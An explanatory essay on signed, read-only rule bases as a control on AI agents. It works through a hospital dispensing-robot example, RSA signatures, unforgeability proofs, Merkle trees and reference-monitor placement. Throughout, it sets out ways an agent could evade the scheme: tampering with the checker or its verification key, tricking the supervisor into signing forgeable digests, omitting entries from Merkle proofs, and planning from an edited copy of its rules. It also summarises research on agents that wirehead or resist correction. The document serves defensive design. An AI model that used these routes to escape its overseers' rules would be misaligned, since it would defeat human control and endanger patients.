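# Signed, read-only knowledge bases: whether cryptography can stop an AI system from rewriting its own rules

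## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A signed, read-only knowledge base is meant to keep an AI system from changing the rules it runs on. A supervisor writes the rules, signs the file with a key that only the supervisor holds, and gives the system a way to check signatures but not to make them. Each time the system loads its rules, a separate component checks the signature and blocks the rules if the check fails. The system can read the rules, reason about them and suggest better ones, but a changed version will not run until the supervisor has signed it. The scheme is attractive because forging a signature is a mathematical problem that nobody knows a practical way to solve, so a more intelligent system should be hardly any better at it than a less intelligent one.

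A robot that fills medication orders on a hospital ward will serve as a running example. Its signed file contains the rule that no adult may receive more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours, along with the facts needed to apply it, such as how much paracetamol each product contains. The robot also keeps a table of patients and doses, which it must be able to write to because it records every dose it dispenses there. When an order for 1 g arrives for a patient who has had 3.5 g since yesterday evening, the robot adds the order to the recorded doses, gets 4.5 g and refuses to fill it.

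The robot is the *agent*, the AI system whose rules the scheme protects and which may have a motive to change them. The *supervisor*, here perhaps the chief pharmacist, is the person or body entitled to change the rules and the only holder of the secret key. The *rule base* is the part of the agent's knowledge that the supervisor fixes, which includes the 4 g limit but not the table of doses. *Read-only* means that the agent can read the rule base but only the supervisor can authorise a change to it. This doesn't make the file physically unchangeable, since it may well sit on an ordinary disk, where any program with write access can overwrite it.

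The proposal relies on two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing the 4 in the paracetamol rule to a 5 produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint would take more computation than anyone has available. A *key pair* is two matching numbers that a program generates together: a secret *signing key* that makes signatures and a public *verification key* that checks them. There is no practical way to work out the signing key from the verification key, so the agent can hold the verification key and study it indefinitely.

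People want different things from a scheme like this and often confuse them. The pharmacist may want to *prevent* the robot from ever applying a 6 g limit. She may want to *detect* that someone has altered the file, even if she only finds out in the evening. After an overdose, investigators will want to *prove who authorised* the limit in force that day. Ward staff will want to *restore* the old rules and get the robot working again.

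A signature serves these purposes unequally. If the checking component works, the signature keeps altered rules from running, because a changed file fails to load. It does not stop anyone from writing to the file, and after a bad write the robot stands idle until someone fixes the file. A valid signature shows that someone used the pharmacist's key, which is good evidence of the pharmacist's authorship only while nobody else has the key. Restoring the rules takes a backup, and the signature helps only by showing that the backup is genuine.

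### An exchange on LessWrong

An early version of the idea, without the cryptography, appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. On 29 December 2011, a user called Costanza opened a "Stupid Questions Open Thread". One participant asked why designers should work to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, when they could simply build an AI that is unable to rewrite itself. The participant's model was a database server, which gathers statistics on its tables and uses them to answer later queries faster, without changing its own code.

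Pressed for details, the participant described an AI with a "knowledge base" holding everything it knows, including a set of heuristics, and a "thought heap" of things it plans to think about, with the most promising on top. The AI repeatedly takes a thought from the heap and does what it prescribes. Restricting the heuristics was supposed to make the AI safe. A heuristic could be an instruction to work out whether some number is irrational, but not to duplicate a heuristic or replace the top-level goal. The AI could simulate having a different goal and think about the result, but it would not adopt that goal.

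Several people replied that such a system would be too weak to be useful, since they expected AI's power to come from rapid self-improvement. The participant answered that copying alone is a large boost, because running a million copies of an AI as good as Stephen Hawking would speed up science dramatically. The more damaging reply was that an AI could bypass the restriction. Any AI of real intelligence has to be able to write and execute algorithms, so it can write a copy of its own source code somewhere else, edit the copy and run that, leaving the original unchanged but irrelevant. Whether this also defeats a *signed* rule base depends on the component that checks the signature and on what an unchecked copy can access.

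Another contributor to the forum did discuss cryptographic signatures, but for rewards rather than rules. The contributor reasoned that if an AI seeks only rewards with a valid signature, the weak point becomes the people who control the private key.

### Why an agent would change its rules

One reply in the thread relied on a paper that the commenter half remembered and first credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. The paper was Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and he includes self-improvement among these drives. He rejects locking up the hardware and hiding the machine code as a remedy, because an intelligent system with enough to gain would look for ways around those barriers. It could alter the runtime, the software that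 executes it, or persuade or trick a human operator into making the change.

He is no more hopeful about building in an aversion to self-modification. A system with a "revulsion" to editing its own code could still build an improved successor, have outside assistants do its calculations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and program that instead. A signature prevents none of this. It does make forging the supervisor's approval practically impossible, which gives a motivated agent more reason to target the runtime and the operator.

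Yet Omohundro also argues that such systems will try to keep their goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still works towards it, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. The LessWrong thread used the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so wouldn't take a pill that made him want to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". That is fair, and other researchers have supplied proofs for goal preservation in particular.

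*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the standard model of an agent that acts, receives a percept (whatever the environment sends back) and acts again. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores over time, multiplying by a further factor γ (below 1) at each step so that later scores count for less. The paper then splits every action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other picks the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The model lets the agent make any modification at any moment, which deliberately overstates what real systems can do.

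What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it values an action, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed to choose future actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes, resists correction |

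The hedonistic agent values an action by the score its *next* utility function will give, plus γ times the value of everything after. It does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can set its own utility to 1 permanently by typing a command in place of a move, and then it only needs to prevent anyone from changing it back.

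The ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but doesn't account for how a new policy would change its later actions. It therefore gives equal value to two actions that differ only in the self-modification, and it may wreck its own programming by accident.

The realistic agent predicts the future using the policy it would really have after the change, and scores that future with its current utility function. A chess program designed this way can know about the bug and leave it alone, because a successor that rated every result as good would lose games, which the current utility function scores as bad. The proof starts with a current policy that is optimal by the original utility function. Installing a next policy that would act worse after some percept lowers the expected score, because the agent gives every percept some probability. An optimal policy therefore never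 installs a worse one, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges them by the current utility function.

Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, reasoning that an agent would otherwise have no reason to change. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that the agent will make only essentially harmless changes however it breaks ties.

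The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and it doesn't stop the chess program from rigging the board software to report wins. The larger problem for a rule base is that the theorem protects only the original utility function, whatever that happens to be, and not a separate rule that the agent treats as an obstacle. Suppose the dispensing robot scores 1 for each order it fills and 0 for each it refuses, and the 4 g limit sits in a separate file that blocks some orders. Deleting the limit leaves the robot's goal unchanged and raises its expected score, so a realistic agent able to delete it would do so, and every later version of that agent would approve.

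The designers could put the limit into the goal itself, so that an overdose scores nothing. The robot would then defend the limit, even against the pharmacist. If the hospital lowered the maximum to 3 g, the robot would have reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems of realistic agents, because an agent whose utility function was specified wrongly will oppose the correction. A signed rule base avoids that problem by keeping the rules outside the agent's goals, where the supervisor can revise them, but the agent may then come to see them as an obstacle. Everitt and colleagues would rather work on the agent's motives, since they think it hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding some way to modify itself. Designers could use both approaches, though a designer who trusted the agent's motives completely would have little use for the signature.

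It is unclear how likely a real machine is to have this motive. One objection on LessWrong was that arguments of this type assume an agent with certain properties and then show that it has them, without giving any reason to expect that someone will build one. Omohundro does claim more than that, applying his argument to neural networks, theorem provers, expert systems and other designs, provided they are powerful enough. But his argument depends heavily on that condition, and the theorems don't establish whether a given ward robot meets it. The designer of a signature check can leave the question open, because the check catches accidental edits as readily as deliberate ones, and the ignorant agent shows that rules can be damaged without any motive.

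### Rules in a file and rules in a language model

The robot described so far is a symbolic system, a program that applies explicit rules written in a formal language. It's clear what to sign in such a system, because the 4 g limit is a line in a file. The program reads the number on that line and compares it with a sum, so changing the number changes the limit.

In an agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, the same limit is spread across several places. Part of it may be an instruction that the model receives at the start of each session. Part may be configuration, such as a list of the tools the agent can call and the largest dose the dispensing tool accepts. The agent may also keep notes from earlier sessions, and a note that a certain consultant's patients are exempt could matter more in practice than the instruction does. Whether the model follows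 the instruction at all depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

Some LessWrong commenters had raised an older form of this difficulty against the restricted knowledge base. One argued that an AI must write code that it will later think with if it is to learn as people do, and that a fixed program working on a passive database will never learn that way. Someone then has to judge which pieces of that code are safe, both individually and in combination.

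A supervisor can sign the instructions, the configuration and the weights, since a hash works on any string of bytes. But her signature on the weights guarantees only that the numbers have not changed, and nobody can identify which of them hold the paracetamol limit. Signing the instructions fixes their text but not what the model does after reading it. Memory is harder still to protect, because an agent must be able to write to its memory to use it. A language-model version of the robot therefore needs the 4 g limit outside the model, in a signed file that a separate component, the *action gate*, compares with every dose the model proposes.

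## How a signed rule base works

Before the robot can check anything, the pharmacist needs a key pair. In RSA, the oldest signature scheme still in wide use, a program picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. The product becomes part of the verification key. The primes must stay secret because anyone who knows them can calculate the signing key. RSA therefore relies on the difficulty of *factoring*, or recovering the primes from their product.

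In an example small enough for a calculator, the primes are 61 and 53 and their product is n = 3233. The program takes e = 17 as the public exponent. It then subtracts 1 from each prime, multiplies the results (60 × 52 = 3120) and finds a number d such that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. Here d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The verification key is the pair (3233, 17) and the signing key is 2753.

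The two exponents undo each other. If you raise a number below 3233 to the power 2753 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3233 (written "mod 3233"), you can recover the original number by raising that remainder to the power 17, again mod 3233.

### From rule to signature

The pharmacist now writes the rules in a format that allows only one way of writing each rule, down to the last byte, with one unit and one order of entries. A hash depends on bytes, not meaning, so "4 g", "4.0 g" and "4000 mg" have unrelated hashes, and even an extra space at the end of a line changes a file's hash. If the robot's software reformatted the file before the check, the check would fail even though nobody had altered the rules.

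It should also exclude files that two programs could read differently. If a file gives the paracetamol limit first as 4 g and then as 6 g, one program may keep the first value and another the last, and the signature is valid for both readings. The signed bytes should also include the ward's name and a version number. Otherwise someone could install another ward's genuine rules, or last year's (a rollback, which needs a separate defence).

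To sign the file, the program first hashes it. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, but suppose the toy file's hash, or *digest*, is 65. The program then raises 65 to the power of the signing key: 65²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 588. The result, 588, is the signature, and it accompanies the file.

On the robot, the checker hashes the file it has received and gets 65. It then calculates 588¹⁷ mod 3233, which is also 65, so it loads the rules. Suppose someone raises the limit to 6 g and the edited file has the digest 66. The old signature still gives 65, which doesn't match, so the checker rejects the file. To get the edited file past the check, a forger would need the signature 2215, the only number below 3233 whose 17th power is 66 mod 3233.

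*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure with real equipment, as part of a larger design for controlling AI systems. The signer plugs a USB key into a terminal that is always offline and is switched off between signings. A program on the terminal hashes the rules and passes the hash to a chip inside the USB key. The chip generated the signing key itself and never releases it, so it outputs only a signature. Someone can then copy the rules and the signature to the enforcing machine over any channel, even an insecure one, because the check will expose tampering. An attacker can still block the delivery, and then the robot doesn't get the new rules.

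In the final step that Wang and colleagues describe, the checker recovers a hash from the signature and compares it with the hash it has computed, which is how RSA verification works. They also allow elliptic-curve signatures, for which the checker tests whether an equation involving the hash, the signature and the verification key holds, without recovering a hash from the signature.

The verification key needs protection too. The US standards agency NIST states in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) that this key need not be secret, but its integrity must be maintained. An agent that can overwrite the numbers 3233 and 17 that make up the key on the robot doesn't have to forge a signature. It can generate its own key pair, install its own verification key and sign the 6 g rule, and the signature will pass the check because it is valid under the new key. NIST gives the example of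 someone who signs a message with their own key pair and claims that it came from the President of the United States.

### Signing and encrypting

Signing the rules is different from encrypting them, though people often assume that protecting them with cryptography means encryption. RSA adds to the confusion because it can do both with the same arithmetic, and some textbooks call a signature "encryption with the private key".

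Encryption stops people from reading a file, but the robot has to read its rules, so it or some component close to it would need the decryption key. An ordinary cipher such as AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so whoever can decrypt the rules can also write new ones and encrypt them correctly.

Encryption also doesn't reliably stop someone without the key from making a useful change. Several common methods pair each bit of the file with a secret bit, and flip it if the secret bit is 1. With these methods, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. Computers usually store the character 4 as 00110100 and the character 6 as 00110110. An attacker who knows where the limit is in the file can therefore change 4 g to 6 g by flipping one bit, without decrypting anything.

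A signature leaves the 4 g rule readable to everyone, including nurses and auditors, and makes any change to it detectable. A hospital that also wanted secrecy would encrypt the rule as well as sign it. NIST's draft guideline *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives an example that combines AES for confidentiality with an elliptic-curve signature on a SHA-256 hash for integrity.

A *message authentication code*, a short tag that a program calculates from the file and a secret key, is a faster way to check integrity than a signature. But the checker needs the same key to verify a tag as the supervisor needs to make one, so an agent that read the checker's memory could approve its own rules. Signatures avoid this problem because the robot needs no secret to verify them.

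### What "unforgeable" means

A signature scheme can fail even if the signing key stays secret. In the toy scheme, anyone can choose a signature first, say 2, and calculate 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752. The number 2 is then a valid signature for any file with the digest 1752. The forger can't choose the digest, and with a real hash function nobody can find a file with that digest, so this trick alone does little harm.

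Another weakness matters more for an agent that is allowed to suggest rules. Suppose the robot persuades the pharmacist to sign two harmless files whose digests are 2 and 33, and receives the signatures 1027 and 2615. Their product mod 3233 is 2215, which is the valid signature for 2 × 33 = 66, the digest of the 6 g file she never saw. Practical RSA signatures avoid this by padding the digest to the full length of n in a prescribed pattern, which the product of two padded digests will almost never have.

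Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called schemes "secure" without specifying the attack. They ranked the possible attacks, from a forger who knows only the verification key up to one who can request signatures on files of its choice and adapt each request to the answers so far. They also ranked the damage. The worst outcome is that the forger calculates the signing key, and the mildest is an *existential forgery*, a valid signature on at least one new file, which may be gibberish. Their standard combines the most powerful attack with the mildest damage, and it amounts to a game:

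1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the forger the verification key.
2. The forger requests signatures on any files it likes, one after another, and the signer provides them all.
3. The forger submits a file and a signature. It wins if the signature passes verification and the file is not one that it had the signer sign.

A scheme is *existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack* if no efficient forger has more than a negligible chance of winning. "Efficient" means the forger's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length k, such as k³. The chance is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other fraction of that form.

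The forger has more power in this game than it would in practice, since a real pharmacist would read the files before signing them. If the scheme meets the standard, a robot that has seen ten years of signed revisions, including many it drafted, is still practically unable to forge a signature on the next one. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that passing on a genuine signature is not forgery, so the robot hasn't broken the scheme if it persuades the pharmacist to sign the 6 g rule or if it reinstalls an old signed file.

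Proving that a scheme meets the standard once looked impossible. The obvious proof shows that anyone who can forge signatures can also factor n. Michael Rabin published a scheme with such a proof in 1979, but an agent that can request signatures can use them to factor n. Signing a number in this scheme means finding a square root of it mod n. Suppose n is again 3233. The agent squares 100, which gives 301 mod 3233, and requests a signature on 301. That number has four square roots, and the signer can't tell which one the agent started from. If the signer returns 1808, the agent adds 100 to get 1908, which shares the factor 53 with 3233. Once it has the factors, the agent can sign anything. Two of the four roots reveal a factor this way, so the attack works about half the time.

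The proof had caused the problem because it turned any method of forging signatures into a method of factoring, so an attacker could use the signer's own answers to factor. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this by having the signer first authenticate a fresh random value, then use that value to authenticate the message. Anyone who could forge these signatures could still factor, but the signer's answers no longer help anyone do so.

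Such a proof is conditional, because it shows that forging is as hard as factoring, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. *Secure Signature Schemes Based on Interactive Protocols* (Cramer, 1994) showed that practical schemes can meet the same standard using other problems, such as the discrete logarithm (recovering x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by a known number), but their difficulty is also an assumption. The proof doesn't rule out forgery by someone with unlimited computing power, who can use the public verification key to test every possible signature until one passes. This takes at most 3233 attempts in the toy scheme.

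Wang and colleagues write that even an AI "endowed with infinite intelligence" could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key, as long as the assumptions hold. The claim depends heavily on that condition. Goldwasser and colleagues list several early schemes that mathematicians broke within a few years. Shamir showed how to forge signatures in Merkle and Hellman's "knapsack" scheme using only the public key. Pollard broke a scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, and two revised versions were broken soon afterwards. These attacks required better ideas rather than enormous computers, and one would expect a more intelligent system to have better ideas. Factoring and discrete logarithms have withstood decades of effort by human mathematicians, which is a good reason to trust them but doesn't prove that they would withstand any intelligence.

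### How much work a forgery takes

The game describes how difficulty grows with key length but doesn't give a figure for any particular key. To get one, cryptographers count the steps in the best known attack. A key has 128 bits of security if that attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core, 3 GHz processor and that each core performs one step per clock cycle. Together the processors would perform 8 × 10⁹ × 128 × 3 × 10⁹, or about 3.07 × 10²¹, steps a second. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ steps (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) would take 1.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or roughly 3.5 billion years. The other rows of the table use the same processors and NIST's estimates of each key type's strength.

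| Steps | Time needed | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸⁰ | 6.6 minutes | 1024 bits | 160 bits |
| 2¹¹² | 54,000 years | 2048 bits | 224 bits |
| 2¹²⁸ | 3.5 billion years | 3072 bits | 256 bits |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ years | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

Wang and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. They assume that an attacker must search 2²⁵⁶ possibilities and will, on average, find the right one halfway through. This assumption is fair for a cipher such as AES with a 256-bit key, because no known method is much better than trying keys. But it overstates the work by an enormous factor for an elliptic-curve signing key of the same length.

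An elliptic curve supplies a large set of points and a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The signing key is a whole number d, and the verification key is the point Q obtained by adding a fixed public point G to itself d times. Computing Q from d is quick, but recovering d from Q requires solving a form of the discrete logarithm problem.

An attacker doesn't have to test every d. Say that d is below 10,000. The attacker writes it as 100a + b, where a and b are both below 100, and makes a table of the 100 points b × G. Then the attacker subtracts 100 × G from Q repeatedly until the result appears in the table. The number of subtractions is a, and the matching entry gives b. The search takes about 200 steps in place of 10,000. In general the work falls to roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, and the square root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2¹²⁸. (Other versions of the attack need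 about as many steps but hardly any table.)

RSA keys have to be longer still, because the best factoring methods are much faster than trying one divisor after another. A 3072-bit RSA key therefore gives only 128 bits of security.

The hash also limits how secure a signature can be. Someone who hashes about 2¹²⁸ different files can expect to find a collision, meaning two files with the same SHA-256 digest. An agent with such a pair could give the pharmacist the harmless file to sign, then attach her signature to the other one. Matching a file she had written herself would take far longer, around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. NIST therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against collisions and treats a signature as only as strong as the weaker of its hash and its signing algorithm. If the hash is the weaker of the two, a longer signing key doesn't make the signature stronger.

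These figures hold only if a program picked the key properly at random, and NIST warns that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys. A program whose only source of randomness was the time of day in seconds could produce only 86,400 different keys, however long the keys were. NIST also doubts that a single number can still summarise an algorithm's strength, partly because attacks keep improving and partly because a large quantum computer would break the algorithms in both columns of the table.

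### One entry out of a million

The checker has to hash the whole file before it can verify any line of it. This is easy for a page of rules, but a national drug database might hold a million entries on a server elsewhere in the hospital, and the robot may need only one. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a structure, the *Merkle tree*, that lets the robot check one entry without fetching the rest.

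Suppose the set has four entries, A, B, C and D. The supervisor's program hashes each entry, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results together. The pharmacist signs only this last hash, called the *root*. To show that C belongs to the set, the server sends C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines that hash with D's, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the signed root. An altered C would produce a different root unless someone had found a collision.

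Each further doubling of the database adds one level to the tree. A database of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above the entries, so the proof for one entry consists of 20 hashes and a note of the entry's position. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. Revising one entry also takes little computation, since the program recalculates only 21 of roughly two million hashes and the pharmacist signs the new root.

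A valid proof shows that an entry belongs to the set but gives no information about the other entries. Suppose the database contains the 4 g limit for adults and a separate 2 g limit for adults who weigh less than 50 kg. If an order would bring a 45 kg patient to 3 g, a server under the agent's influence could send the 4 g entry with a valid proof and omit the 2 g entry. Every hash would match, and the robot would dispense an overdose even though no one had altered the database.

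The remedy is to sort the entries before building the tree. To prove that there is no entry for adults under 50 kg, the server must then send the two entries on either side of where that entry would be, and prove that they are in neighbouring positions, such as 700,001 and 700,002. No entry can lie between them. This takes two ordinary proofs, or at most 1,280 bytes. To prove that it has sent *every* paracetamol entry, the server sends the unbroken run of them along with the neighbour at each end. Both methods depend on the supervisor's program having sorted the entries correctly, because a missing entry could be anywhere in an unsorted list.

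An absence proof covers only the entry that the checker requested. The relevant rule might be filed under liver disease, or under a drug the patient already takes. The action gate therefore has to use the patient's record and the order to work out for itself which entries to request. If the agent chooses them, it can leave one out, and valid proofs for the others won't reveal the gap.

None of these proofs concerns the dose either. Gabbay (2026) observes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that signatures certify origin but cannot show in advance that an action complies with a policy. He proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof of compliance to each action, which a verifier can check without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. His method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false.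 An equation becomes the squared difference of its two sides, a limit becomes 0 if met and 1 if not, and "and" becomes addition.

For the patient with 3500 mg of paracetamol on record and an order for 1000 mg, the claim that the new total is 4500 mg gives (4500 − 3500 − 1000)² = 0, which means true. The claim that the total is within 4000 mg gives 1. The sum is 1, so the combined claim is false, and the agent has practically no chance of producing a valid certificate for it. The gate may as well do such a small sum itself, and the method looks more useful where checking a policy takes long calculations. As Gabbay acknowledges, a certificate doesn't show that the policy is right. It also wouldn't reveal a wrong figure in the patient's record.

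### The agent next to the checker

A signed rule base is appealing partly because signatures have long been successful at protecting software updates, bank transfers and electronic documents. In those uses, a forgery would normally hurt the party that checks the signature. A phone's owner, for example, wants the phone to reject a fake update. An attacker on the network can send files to the phone but can't control how the phone checks them.

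In the dispensing robot, however, the agent that might gain from a 6 g limit could be running on the same computer as the checker, perhaps with permission to write to the same memory. The check ends by comparing two numbers, 65 and 66 in the toy example, and a program that can alter the checker can make it skip the comparison without factoring anything. Games consoles are a closer parallel than phones. The manufacturer signs the games, but the customer has the console and may want to run unsigned software. Customers have repeatedly done so by exploiting flaws in the console's software or hardware, without breaking the mathematics of the signatures.

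NIST warns that following its signature standard doesn't make a particular implementation secure, let alone the system around it. The game that defines unforgeability has the same limit. In its last step, the forger submits a file and a signature, and a referee verifies them. The game assumes the forger cannot interfere with the referee, so the proofs apply to the robot only as long as the agent cannot interfere with the checker.

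## The component that checks the signature

A signature has no effect unless some program acts on it. If the robot's software reads the rule file without verifying it, anyone who can write to the disk can change the 4 g limit to 6 g and leave the old signature attached, and the robot will apply the new limit. A program that verifies the file, logs the failure and loads the rules anyway is only slightly better, since the pharmacist may not read the log until after an overdose. The checker has to refuse the file to keep the 6 g limit from taking effect.

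The checker also has to refuse a file that has no signature. Programmers can easily get this wrong, for instance by writing a loader that verifies a signature if it finds one but also accepts unsigned files so that colleagues can test drafts. Deleting the signature would then be enough to get the 6 g rule accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommend "fail-safe defaults", which means denying access unless something explicitly permits it. A missing signature, an unreadable file and a crash halfway through the calculation should therefore all count as failures.

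The signature therefore moves the problem from the rule base to the checker. An agent with a motive to raise the limit gains nothing by editing the file, so it has to alter the checker, replace the verification key or find a way to avoid the check. This is still progress, because the checker is easier to protect than the rules. The pharmacist may revise the rules every month, but the checker performs the same calculation on every version and can stay the same for years. Because it is small and rarely changes, a hospital can put a lot of effort into protecting it.

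### Three requirements from 1972

Computer scientists worked out what such a component needs long before anyone was building AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers safely, and it asked a panel of specialists how to do this. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's conclusions. Computer security at the time mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried more about a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and writes programs to subvert the software that enforces the rules. An AI agent that can write and run code is in much the same position.

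Anderson's solution is the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by any program to use any data, device or other program. It consults a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations where row and column meet. In the robot's table, the agent's row would have "read" under the rule file and nothing under the checker. Anderson sets three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

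1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A mechanism is tamper-proof if nobody can alter it, either with a program or by hand. For the robot, this applies to the checker's code, the verification key, and the memory where the checker stores its verdict.

The rule that the mechanism must always be invoked is hard to satisfy because software tends to develop several ways of doing the same thing. The robot might load rules at start-up, after a network update and from a maintenance menu that engineers use for testing. If the maintenance menu skips the check, then by Anderson's reasoning the menu is part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. It becomes part of the *trusted base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection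 to hold.

The mechanism has to be small so that people can establish that it works in every case. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) takes "small enough" to mean that this can be proved. Hiring experts to attack the system is no substitute, because a successful attack reveals some flaws but not the rest, and a failed one shows only that those experts failed. Anderson adds that every known team of such experts had succeeded up to then.

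A Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the period, shows how the requirements work together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also open to tampering, as attackers had already broken into it several times.

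Anderson also lists what the reference monitor relies on but does not provide: correct identification of users, guards and locks, secure communication lines, and working hardware. Even a perfect checker in the dispensing robot would rely on the same things.

### Where the checker runs

The easiest place to put the check is inside the agent's program, as a function the program calls before it reads the rules. If the agent can alter that program, it can delete the call, make the function report success every time, or substitute its own verification key. Copy protection has the same weakness, because the customer controls the computer and can edit out the check for a paid licence. The seller can repeat the check in fifty places and scramble the code around it, which slows the customer down but doesn't make the edit impossible. These measures would delay an agent that reads code quickly less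 than they would delay a person.

A check in the agent's own program still catches disk errors, half-finished updates and careless edits. Moving the check into another program doesn't by itself make it stronger. Suppose a language model chooses the robot's actions and can run commands on the robot's computer, while a separate program verifies the rules. If the model's commands run with the same permissions as that program, the model can alter the check as easily as if it were in the agent's own program.

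The checker and the agent need different permissions, which the operating system can enforce. An administrator runs the checker under an account that the agent cannot use, and gives the agent read-only access to the rule file, the verification key and the checker's code. To change any of these, the agent would need to gain administrator access or exploit a flaw in the operating system.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in a sandbox (a restricted environment), uses this kind of arrangement. According to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026), NemoClaw fixes the limits on file access when it creates the sandbox, blocks network connections by default and keeps the agent's configuration in a directory that is immutable and "hash-verified". NVIDIA claims that even a prompt-injected agent, one following instructions planted in the material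 it reads, cannot relax its own policy. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns what the agent can change while running. A hash check also needs a trusted record of the correct hash, which someone has to replace whenever the configuration changes, whereas a signature check can use the same verification key for every revision.

The weakness of this placement is the size of the trusted base. The core of an operating system has unrestricted access to the whole machine, so a flaw anywhere in it may expose the checker. The core of Linux now has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but nobody could analyse even that part completely. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a small "security kernel". In one version, each user gets a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the security kernel is in the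 layer that separates these computers. An agent could then take over its entire operating system without reaching a checker in the layer below.

A designer can also give the checker its own machine, connected to the agent's computer by a cable that carries only orders, each consisting of a patient, a drug and a dose. Even if the agent controlled everything on its own side, it could only send orders. Anderson recommended that the Air Force evaluate a similar design, which spread the operating system's functions over physically separate machines. He also noted that a malicious user who can only send queries has far fewer tools than one who can write programs. Such a user can still look for flaws by sending nonsense values or interrupting at unexpected moments.

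| Where the checker runs | What the agent needs to load a 6 g rule | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own program | Write access to that program | Everything, including the agent |
| In the operating system | A flaw in the operating system or checker, or an administrator's access | The checker, the operating system and the hardware |
| On a separate machine | A flaw in how that machine handles orders, or access to it by another route | The checker and everything else on that machine |

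A separate machine costs money, and the robot stops whenever the cable fails. The separation is also easy to undo by accident. If the hospital's technicians use the same password for both machines and the agent finds it stored on its own computer, the agent can log in to the other machine instead of only sending it orders.

### The agent that edits a copy

None of these placements stops the agent from copying the rules. It has to read them to plan, so it can copy them into its own memory, change 4 g to 6 g, and plan from the edited version. The signed file remains on the disk and passes every check. Better protection for the original file therefore doesn't answer the LessWrong objection about edited copies.

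An operating system can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid signature, which would stop the agent from running an edited copy of its code as an ordinary program. But the agent could get around this with a signed program that takes its instructions from a data file, because the program will follow whatever instructions the file contains. The interpreted layer that Omohundro described would work this way. A language model makes this even easier, because an instruction in its notes to assume a maximum of 6 g can have the same effect as an edited rule. To prevent this, the checker would have to inspect every intermediate step of the agent's reasoning and decide which steps were functioning as rules, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

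The rules that decide the dose are the ones that matter to the patient, so the action gate has to stand between the agent and the drug drawer, with its own verified copy of the rules. If the agent, working from its 6 g version, orders 1 g for the patient who has already had 3.5 g, the gate applies the signed 4 g limit and keeps the drawer shut. The gate never uses the agent's copy, so this holds however the agent arrived at the order.

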